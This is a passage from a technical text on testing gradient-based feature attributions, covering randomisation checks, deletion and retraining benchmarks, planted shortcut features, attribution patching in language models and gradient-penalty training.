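The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers of the network were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. A second test compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise their training images. The gradient maps differed between the two, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit in an image of a zero when the labels had been shuffled.

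Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. The ranking by signed score, however, lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remains because both methods multiply gradients by the input (or by its distance from the baseline). For a digit on a black background, even a random network produces a map that looks like the digit, because the black pixels score zero.

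Failing this test is more informative than passing it. A map that stays the same after random weights replace the learned ones can't show what the learned weights do. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. If a network's two logits share the term 100·x₂, their gradients would pass, although x₂ has no effect on any probability. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map would then pass because noise had changed it, whether or not the original was accurate.

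### Deletion and insertion curves

A more direct test removes features in the order of their attributions, highest first, and tracks the output. Let x⁽ⁱ⁾ be the input after i of its n features have been replaced with some neutral value. The deletion score is the average output along the way,

(1/n) · Σᵢ f(x⁽ⁱ⁾),

and a low score counts as good, because it means that the output fell early. The insertion test starts from an input made only of replacement values and restores the features in the same order. There a high score is good.

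Both scores depend on the replacement value. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 network. The ranking changed considerably depending on whether pixels were replaced with zeros, noise, average colours or shuffled patches.

They proved that the problem exists even in a linear model. Setting feature j to zero lowers the output by wⱼ·xⱼ, so gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion rank the features best. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by wⱼ/2 on average, whatever xⱼ is, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad rank them best. In the earlier example of two investments, withdrawing the money affects the final capital most for the $100,000 investment, while adding a random fraction of a dollar affects it most for the investment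 with the higher return. A deletion test therefore favours attribution methods that measure the effect of the same kind of change the test makes to the input.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. If the test zeroes features and tracks the predicted probability, a method that scores features by zeroing them should in theory do best.

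Insertion rankings were more stable across replacement values, but Picard and colleagues found that this was because insertion relies more on unnatural images. They measured how unnatural an altered image was by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and the nearest representation from real data. Highly unnatural images accounted for 80% of the insertion score, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to real ones. Since insertion begins with an image unlike any photograph, it favors whichever method makes the image familiar to the network in the fewest steps.

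Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing replacement values they tested both removed information and kept the images natural. With most of them, the network made confident predictions even when the whole image consisted of replacement values, so those values were not neutral. The researchers proposed taking replacement values from images optimised to give zero activation in the network's second-to-last layer. These gave a better trade-off between the two goals, but they have to be made separately for each network.

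### Redundant features

Suppose that replacement values caused no trouble at all. Removing features one at a time could still miss a dependence. The function that illustrated DeepLIFT is an example. It equals

f(x) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1),

and at (1, 1) both slopes are zero and setting either feature alone to 0 changes nothing. But setting both to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. The gradient and the single removals agree with each other, and anyone who took their agreement as confirmation would conclude that neither feature matters.

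When all ten features in min(x₁ + … + x₁₀, 1) equal 1, there are 1,022 ways to remove some but not all of them, and none changes the output. A network that can recognise a dog from its ears, muzzle or legs may behave similarly.

Removing the features together or trying different inputs can uncover the dependence. Removing them together shows that the group matters, but not which of its members do. With different inputs, such as (1, 0), setting x₁ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, which proves that the model depends on x₁ if such inputs are permitted.

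Deletion and insertion tests change features together, but redundant features cause a different problem for them. One example adds a weak third feature, giving f(x) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 0.1·x₃, and starts from (1, 1, 1) with zero as the replacement value.

| Order of features | Deletion score (low is good) | Insertion score (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.70 | 1.07 |
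| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The gradient and single removals both rank x₃ first, because it is the only feature that affects the output when changed alone. They score badly on at least one test however the tie between x₁ and x₂ is broken, so the theoretical advantage of zeroing features individually disappears when features are redundant. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which is the best order for deletion. The best order for insertion is different, because restoring x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is back, so no ranking can be best on both tests.

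Redundancy may thus contribute to the contradictions that *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports from earlier work, in which methods that did well on deletion did poorly on insertion and vice versa. These contradictions don't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce attributions that maximise the insertion score. They show that the best ranking identifies the best set of features of every size, provided that these sets are nested, so that the best pair includes the best single feature, and so on. The function max(0.5·x₁, x₂·x₃) at (1, 1, 1) breaks this condition, because x₁ is the single feature that preserves the most output, but the best pair is x₂ and x₃. The paper's attributions scored higher on these curves than those of the methods it compared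 them with, as expected given their training, but any flaws in the curves also affect the scores.

### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues showed that unnatural inputs can sharply reduce a network's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for classification had therefore survived, and the first network failed largely because it had never seen such images.

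The ROAR (remove and retrain) test ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, then trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. If the attribution is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

Hooker and colleagues showed in a small experiment why retraining the model after removing features might help. They generated data with 16 features, of which 4 were informative, and removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they started removing the informative features.

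On ImageNet, a dataset of birds and a dataset of food, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, no matter what fraction of pixels was removed. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which only detects edges. SmoothGrad did worse than random too. Only two variants did much better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

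The sign of the scores probably explains part of the gradient's poor result. Squaring the gradient, without averaging, made it perform slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change the order of absolute values, so the unsquared ranking seems to have used signed scores. That would have placed pixels with strongly negative slopes last, even though the output was sensitive to them. But the sign can't explain the much larger gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

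### What retraining measures

Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but the test then no longer measures the original network. Suppose that two features are always equal and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution ranks that feature highest. ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the copy, and accuracy doesn't change, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop once all the copies are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as indicating the key features of the dataset more than those of a particular network.

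The pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already warned. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, removing the pixels that a good map highlights leaves a hole on the same side as the object, and the new network can classify the image by the hole's position. Accuracy then stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

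Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, separated this leak from the effect that ROAR is meant to measure. Let C be the class, M the pattern of removed pixels and x′ the altered image, and let I(a; b) be the information that a and b share. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right, the quantity of interest, is the information about the class in the remaining pixel values once the pattern is known. The second is the information about the class from the pattern alone. The third could offset the second, but it is zero if the pattern is visible in the altered image, as it is when every removed pixel has the same colour.

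Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the patterns of which pixels had been removed, without any pixel values. With the patterns from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

ROAD (remove and debias) replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes it hard to tell which pixels are missing. Attribution methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero when a fixed colour replaced the pixels, and 0.59 with the new filling. The ranking also hardly depended on retraining any more, so ROAD skips that step. It takes 42 seconds per method instead of 100 minutes.

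Among four variants of integrated gradients, the SmoothGrad version ranked last when the most important pixels were removed first and replaced with a fixed colour. With the new way of filling in removed pixels, it ranked first.

Even with ROAD, an attribution map can score better without containing more information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it can't add such information. A Gaussian blur still improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD, though some of the differences were small.

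The shape of the removed regions appears to explain this. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so a network can make up for scattered gaps but not for one large gap. When half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs was removed, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% if they formed a random rectangle. Neither pattern of removal depends on a network. Across attribution methods, the smoothness of the map accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

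Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did best in their ROAR test, seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered over the image. The two methods may have done best because they found the pixels that the network used or because they removed compact regions, and ROAR can't distinguish between these explanations.

Song and colleagues also proved that a map with no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than one with full information. In their example, an image consists of two random bits and the label copies the first. If a map always ranks the first bit highest, deleting that bit removes all information about the label, so the map gets the best possible score even if the model being explained uses the second bit.

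### DiffROAR and BlockMNIST

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, asked whether pixels with large gradients are more useful for classification than pixels with small ones. For each image they kept only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero. They did the same with the k% that had the smallest gradients, trained a new network on each version of the dataset, and took the difference:

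DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

A random ranking scores zero on average. ResNets with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative scores whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Simple fully connected networks scored above zero on photographs of house numbers, but often no better than random on pictures of clothes.

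Networks with adversarial training scored higher on all four datasets. This method alters each training image slightly, in the direction that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Allowing larger alterations during training raised the scores further.

Shah and colleagues point out that DiffROAR relies on the new networks learning the same features as the original. They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image indicated its class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same for both classes.

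Networks reached 99.99% accuracy on this task, and blanking out the square hardly ever changed the predicted class. Yet the gradient highlighted the square's block as well as the digit's after ordinary training, and highlighted only the digit after adversarial training.

Shah and colleagues' explanation, which they call feature leakage, is that the gradient for one image also highlights places where useful features appear in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit, as the explanation predicts.

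They also proved a result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In the simplest version of their data, an input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. One classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin has a gradient that is the same size in each of the first five positions and zero in the last five. This gradient shows which positions can contain the label, but not which one does in a given input.

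The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ has the same property and is easier to analyse. At (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …), all five slopes are 1. These slopes are correct, because changing x₃, for example, would change the output. Likewise, drawing part of a digit over the square in a BlockMNIST image might well change a network's answer. The gradient is misleading only when used to show which part of a particular image led to the prediction. For the sum, gradient times input does identify the part that led to the output, with a score of 1 for x₁ and 0 for the rest.

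The same example suggests why adversarial training helps. If an adversary may change every number by up to 0.35, it can lower the sum from 1 to 1 − 5·0.35 = −0.75 and flip the classification. A classifier that ignores small values resists this:

g(x) = Σⱼ [ReLU(xⱼ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xⱼ − 0.5)], for j = 1 to 5.

At the same input, g is 0.5, and no permitted attack lowers it below 0.15. The slope of g is 1 for x₁ and zero for every other feature. Shah and colleagues saw this pattern in small networks after adversarial training.

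But g still depends on x₃. Changing x₃ from 0 to −1 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, even though the slope in x₃ is zero. A gradient that marks only the evidence in the present image is better for explaining one prediction but worse for finding everything the model could respond to, which an auditor needs to know to rule out a shortcut feature.

### Planted features

Researchers have recently planted a feature and checked whether attributions reveal which networks use it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using three datasets. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it was uncorrelated with the class. In the third, no images had it.

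Networks trained on the first dataset had learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a network gives a random dog image a higher score than a random cat image. That chance was 0.92 on test images with the same link between watermarks and dogs as the training images, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark reached 0.89 on both test sets.

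The attributions barely reflected this difference, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector. Clark and colleagues compared the average score inside the watermark's area with the average over the whole image, using integrated gradients and four other methods, but not the plain gradient. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio of these averages, while whether the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs explained at most 3%.

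Attributions also failed to show the shortcut in images without a watermark. If a network has learned the shortcut, a missing watermark means the image probably shows a cat, so the area where the watermark would be is informative too. Yet the ratio for these images was usually close to 1, the value for an area of average importance.

Some of the high scores may be justified. Networks trained without watermarks can still react to them, and the ones tested performed slightly worse when half of the test images had a watermark (0.87) than when none did (0.90). A network may also need the watermarked pixels to work out what lies underneath. A high score may therefore be right that the network depends on those pixels, but it doesn't show that the network uses the watermark to recognise dogs. Multiplying by the input probably contributes to the high scores too, as in the randomisation tests. In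 a companion experiment, bright areas received much lower scores when small numbers stood for bright pixels and large numbers for dark ones.

Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, report a better result for graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as scientific papers that cite one another. They added a yes-or-no feature present in 95% of the items in one class and 5% of all other items, trained new networks, and averaged the absolute integrated gradients over ten varied items from that class. The added feature ranked among the top three in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine.

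This result shows that integrated gradients can alert an auditor to a strong shortcut when the features are table columns instead of pixels. It is weaker evidence that the scores distinguish a feature the network uses from one that is merely common. The planted feature was always linked to the class, so the test had no equivalent of the uninformative watermark. With a baseline of zero, absent features score zero, so a feature present in nearly every item of the class has an advantage over words that occur in only a few.

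Results for images remain less encouraging. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) report that tracing predictions back to regions of particular training images revealed shortcuts based on small patches, which conventional attributions did not expose.

### Which conclusions survive

The case against guided backpropagation holds because it doesn't rely on removing pixels or using a second network. The BlockMNIST test doesn't rely on either one. It shows that a large gradient on part of an image doesn't mean that part contains the evidence for the prediction, but it doesn't show that the network is insensitive to that part.

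The claim that gradients are worse than random at finding important pixels is much less secure. ROAR's scores depend on the signs of the attributions, the shape of the removed regions and what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. The rankings of attribution methods are even less secure, since changing how the removed pixels were filled in moved one method from last place to first. Bilodeau and colleagues avoided both large removed regions and retraining by changing single features slightly. They also found gradients uninformative on images, though often useful on tabular data.

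Attribution maps highlighted the watermark even for networks that had no reason to use it, so a bright patch there was not evidence that a network had learned a shortcut. Making the watermark equally common on cats and dogs did reveal the shortcut, because the networks that relied on it then performed much worse.

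## Gradient estimates checked against interventions in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, so only that many embeddings occur as inputs. The gradient at an embedding describes the effect of changing it slightly, but unlike a slightly changed pixel, a slightly changed embedding generally matches no real input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that a blend of two inputs exists only as embeddings, not as text.

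Because no small change to a token is permitted, even a non-zero slope doesn't prove that the model depends on it. A model could have a steep slope at every embedding and still give the same output for every token. What matters is the finite-change effect of swapping one token for another. If e is the embedding of the present token and e′ that of its replacement, the first-order estimate of this effect is

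(e′ − e) · ∇f,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding at that position. The attraction is speed. A prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about five million single swaps, and measuring each one takes a run of the model. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at all 100 positions, after which each estimate is a short multiplication.

### Estimates for input tokens

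Few studies directly compare gradient estimates with the effects of real token swaps. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports a test in which the gradient ranked the best swap first 9% of the time and among its top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than chance with a large vocabulary, but the gradient's first choice is usually wrong. Programs that search for token replacements therefore use the gradient only to make a shortlist. *ADAPT* (2026) describes one such program, which samples candidates from the tokens with the most promising gradients, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), these programs try many candidates to make up for inaccurate gradient predictions.

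Low scores, which an auditor must rely on to rule out dependence on a token, seem to be the least informative. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the effects of editing tokens in the responses of two recent models. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, which the paper tentatively attributes to noise dominating among the many tokens with low scores.

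Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use token estimates in training. A reward model scores each step of a solution to a maths problem, and they divide that score among the step's tokens according to the estimated effect of replacing each token with a padding token. For one model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 53.8%, compared with 50.6% when all the tokens in a step received the same reward. Accuracy was 51.4% when the replacement was a vector of zeros instead of a padding token. Wu and colleagues suggest that the reward model's training had never included such a vector, which may make the estimate less reliable. The improvement indicates that the estimates contain useful information, but the researchers did not compare them with the measured effects of actually replacing tokens.

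### Patching internal values

Most of the evidence concerns components inside the model, such as attention heads, which move information between positions, and the neurons of the layers between them (MLP layers). Activation patching measures what a component contributes by running the model on two inputs. A common example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The other input changes a name so that the answer changes. The researcher runs the model on the first input again, replaces one component's value a with the value a′ it had on the second, and records the change in output:

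effect = f(x, with a set to a′) − f(x).

Activation patching measures the effect of a finite change to an internal value. It replaces that value with one the component takes on a second input, rather than with zero, which the component might never produce. The result still depends on the choice of second input and output measure, and Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus in the literature on how to make these choices.

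Each effect takes a forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron values on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. To avoid billions of passes, Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a linear estimate,

(a′ − a) · ∇ₐf(x),

where ∇ₐf(x) is the gradient with respect to the component's value on the first input. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together. The formula is the same as for a token swap, with the component's value in place of the embedding.

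The table shows it applied to three simple paths from a component to the output, along with the estimate when the gradient is taken halfway between a and a′.

| Output as a function of a | Change in a | Estimate | Midpoint estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 2 to 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1/(1 + exp(−a)) | 6 to −6 | −0.03 | −3 | −0.995 |
| a − (a − 0.1a²) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On a linear path, the slope never changes and the estimate is exact.

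The function 1/(1 + exp(−a)) is the weight an attention head gives to one token when only that token's score, a, varies. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, so the gradient estimate is 97% smaller than the actual effect of lowering the score to −6. The curve is steepest at 0, and using the gradient there to estimate the same effect gives a result three times too large.

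In the last row, the component directly raises the output by a, and a later layer responds by lowering it by a − 0.1a². The direct effect of the change is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total effect is 0.1. The gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1, an error of only 11%, but this estimate cancels the direct effect, so the component appears to do nothing. The midpoint gradient is exact here. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that midpoint gradients also came close to the true patching effect in its measurements, but the attention example shows that they are not always accurate.

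### Correcting for saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching misses important components mainly because of saturation and cancellation. Their corrected method, AtP\*, addresses each problem separately.

An attention head computes its scores by comparing a query from the current position with keys from that position and the ones before it. For changes to queries and keys, AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. In the table's attention example, this gives −0.995, the true effect. Doing this for all the queries and keys in a model adds less computation than two forward passes.

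To handle cancellation, the method repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. In the last row of the table, blocking the later layer leaves the direct effect of 1, while the other passes still give 0. In a network of ten layers, the formula of Kramár and colleagues then gives a score of 1/9. This is close to the true effect of 0.1 only by coincidence, but the component no longer ranks last.

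The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in, with activations patched in from a prompt about Beijing. Plain attribution patching ranked many queries and keys with large effects too low, and recomputing the attention weights fixed most of these errors. Among neurons, the correction for cancellation raised the ranks of three that the plain method had badly underrated. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if indirect effects cancelled most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so its low rank needs another explanation.

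Cancellation depends on the prompt, and averaging over many prompts made the correction for it less useful. For neurons studied over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the method without the correction.

They judged methods by how many forward passes each needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes used to test candidates directly. By this measure, plain attribution patching clearly beat the other shortcuts they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and did nearly as well on a pair of unrelated passages of text. But they did not report how close the estimated effects came to the true ones, or how often the method overrated a component, because direct tests would expose such errors.

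### Connections between components

Researchers often want to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each of the 32,491 connections between heads and layers in GPT-2 small, a model with about 120 million parameters. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) finds that these estimates explain only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The slope of the best-fitting line suggests that the estimates are about twice as large as the true effects, but random errors in the estimates would also flatten the line, so the factor of two is uncertain. For the worst outliers, however, the paper found that the output levelled off as the value moved from a to a′, which makes a linear estimate too large.

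Hanna and colleagues combine the method with integrated gradients. They multiply the change in a connection's value by the average of the gradients at five points between the two inputs. Using five points along the change in score would give an estimate of −0.98 for the saturated attention weight. But they blend the embeddings of the two inputs, so all the components change together along the path. The average gradient is therefore not the average slope for patching one connection, and using more points does not necessarily bring the estimate closer to the true effect.

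Averaging the gradient over blended inputs also makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions differ from its original ones. The plain gradient is useless for this measure. Before patching, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every component gets a score of zero. At the blended inputs, the gradient is no longer zero.

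To compare the methods, Hanna and colleagues built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small and replaced the values on every connection outside the circuit with values from the other input. A circuit is faithful if it preserves the model's performance after this replacement. On subject–verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", circuits from the plain gradient were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because the plain gradient underrated a vital connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the averaged gradients found. On the task with Mary and John, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits built from true effects quickly passed 80%.

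The averaged scores produced more faithful circuits but were not more accurate by every measure. Their correlation with the true effects was above 0.8 on every task, higher than that of the plain gradient scores, but their errors were not consistently smaller. The plain scores came closer to the true ranking over all the connections. The averaged scores overlapped more with the true ranking only among roughly the top 50 connections, which matter most for a small circuit.

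### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to larger models and harder tasks. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measured how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's. The table shows the scores for the name task and for difficult school science questions, where 0 is best.

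| Source of the scores | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| True effects of single connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Plain gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Gradients averaged over blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Averaged gradients performed best overall but did not consistently beat the plain gradient. Of the eleven combinations of model and task, averaged gradients did better in four, the plain gradient did better in three, and the two tied in four.

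The poor result for true effects in Qwen is more surprising, because these are what the gradients estimate. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples to measure them because each measurement is slow. They also point out that the effects of patching connections one at a time may not predict what happens when thousands change together. Redundant features cause the same problem in deletion tests. A good score on the benchmark therefore shows that a method finds circuits that work, but is little evidence of whether it estimates individual effects correctly.

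### How far the estimates miss

Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. It was 15% to 22% on the name task in all five models tested, and 42% to 69% on factual recall. Larger models did no better. The way the input was changed may explain part of the gap between tasks, because the name task swapped one name for another while the factual task replaced a word with a random token.

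Errors can be much worse for large components. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) patched the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large on 100 pairs of name prompts. The gradient estimates were almost uncorrelated with the true effects (0.006). When they changed the rules of the backward pass, for example by treating attention weights and the scaling factors of normalisation layers as constants, the correlation rose to 0.956 without extra passes. Kramár and colleagues had already advised caution with whole layers, since a larger change is more likely to leave the region where the model is close to linear.

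The accuracy of gradient estimates also depends on the type of model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.089) between gradient estimates and true effects in π₀.₅, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. For one kind of altered instruction, the gradient estimate was the largest positive one, but the true effect was negative.

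Gradient estimates did well in other tests. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) scales down the internal state at single reasoning tokens in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compares the fall in the log-probability of the answer with the linear estimate. The median ratio between the two was within about 10% of the predicted value. The test covered only eight chains of reasoning, and only the quarter of internal states with the largest effects. A median can look accurate even when individual estimates are far too high or too low. Shrinking the internal state at a token's position is also different from changing the token itself.

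### Using estimates to decide what to test

Gradient estimates can be far off on the size of effects and still produce a good shortlist of components. Zhang and Wang report that, on the name task in GPT-2, the 20 attention heads with the highest gradient estimates included 19 of the 20 with the largest true effects. Testing 20 or 40 heads directly is easy and exposes any whose effects were overestimated, but it can't catch important components that were left off the shortlist.

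Zhang and Wang therefore flag estimates that curvature could overturn. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the linear estimate,

R = |½·δᵀHδ| / |∇ₐf · δ|,

where δ = a′ − a and H is the Hessian with respect to the component's value. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, though most flagged estimates were not that bad. Recalculating only the flagged components can save much of the work. With a threshold of 0.1, it achieved 97% of the improvement available from second-order corrections at 28% of the computation.

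Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for untested components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, take the median error, and add it to all the remaining estimates. This reduced the average error by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to test only the components with the highest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For a component's average effect over many factual prompts, corrections learned on other prompts cut the error by 75% to 79%.

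Either approach can miss important components. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components outside the shortlist. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't, and derive an upper limit on the component's own effect at a chosen confidence level. The limit tightens as they patch more subsets. The method assumes that the effects of components roughly add up when several change at once, so it is more likely to miss components that compensate for one another.

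## Penalising the gradient of an unwanted feature

Developers can use gradients to change a model as well as to explain it. If a feature should not affect the output, they can add the size of the output's gradient with respect to that feature to the training loss. Training then pushes this gradient towards zero while fitting the labels. The penalty removes the model's dependence on the feature only if a small gradient at the training inputs implies a small effect when the feature changes by a realistic amount.

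### The mask and the loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give the example of a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. The pattern was real, but it arose because those patients had received better care. More records of the same kind would only have confirmed it, so they proposed also specifying during training which features the model should ignore.

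An expert supplies a mask A with a row for each training example and a column for each feature. The entry Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j is irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. Let pₙₖ be the probability that the model gives to class k, and let yₙₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The training loss is

Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ·log pₙₖ + λ₁·Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂·Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the cross-entropy. The second is the gradient penalty, which squares the gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to each masked feature. The third is weight decay, which discourages large weights θᵢ.

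Ross and colleagues could also have rewarded large slopes on the relevant features. They decided against it because even a feature the model should use can have a small slope far from the boundary between classes, and because nobody knows in advance how large that slope should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is zero.

Each example has its own row in the mask, so a pixel can be irrelevant in one image and relevant in another. A row of zeros adds nothing to the penalty, so experts need to annotate only some of the examples. Experts may sometimes mark the wrong features, so the method discourages the use of masked features instead of deleting them.

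The strength λ₁ is hard to choose by the usual method, accuracy on held-out data, because a model that uses the shortcut will score well if that data contains the same shortcut. The researchers recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss have similar magnitudes. In their test, accuracy was highest in that range, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. A much larger λ₁ makes the cross-entropy negligible, and the model then does no better than guessing.

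### The second backward pass

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the inputs, so training has to differentiate twice. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, introduced this technique to make networks do better on new data. They had no mask and wanted small changes anywhere in the input to leave the outputs unchanged, so they added to the usual loss a term that depends on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. According to Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun derived the formulas only for networks with one hidden layer.

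Software now derives the formulas automatically. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass computes its slope with respect to each input feature. The software records the steps of that backward pass as if they were further layers of the network, then squares the masked slopes and adds them to the loss. A second backward pass through all the recorded steps computes the slopes of this loss with respect to the weights, without building the Hessian. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023), training on images of skin lesions took 2.3 times as long with the penalty as without it.

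A network with one hidden unit shows what the second pass can change. Let

f(s) = w₂·ReLU(w₁·s + b),

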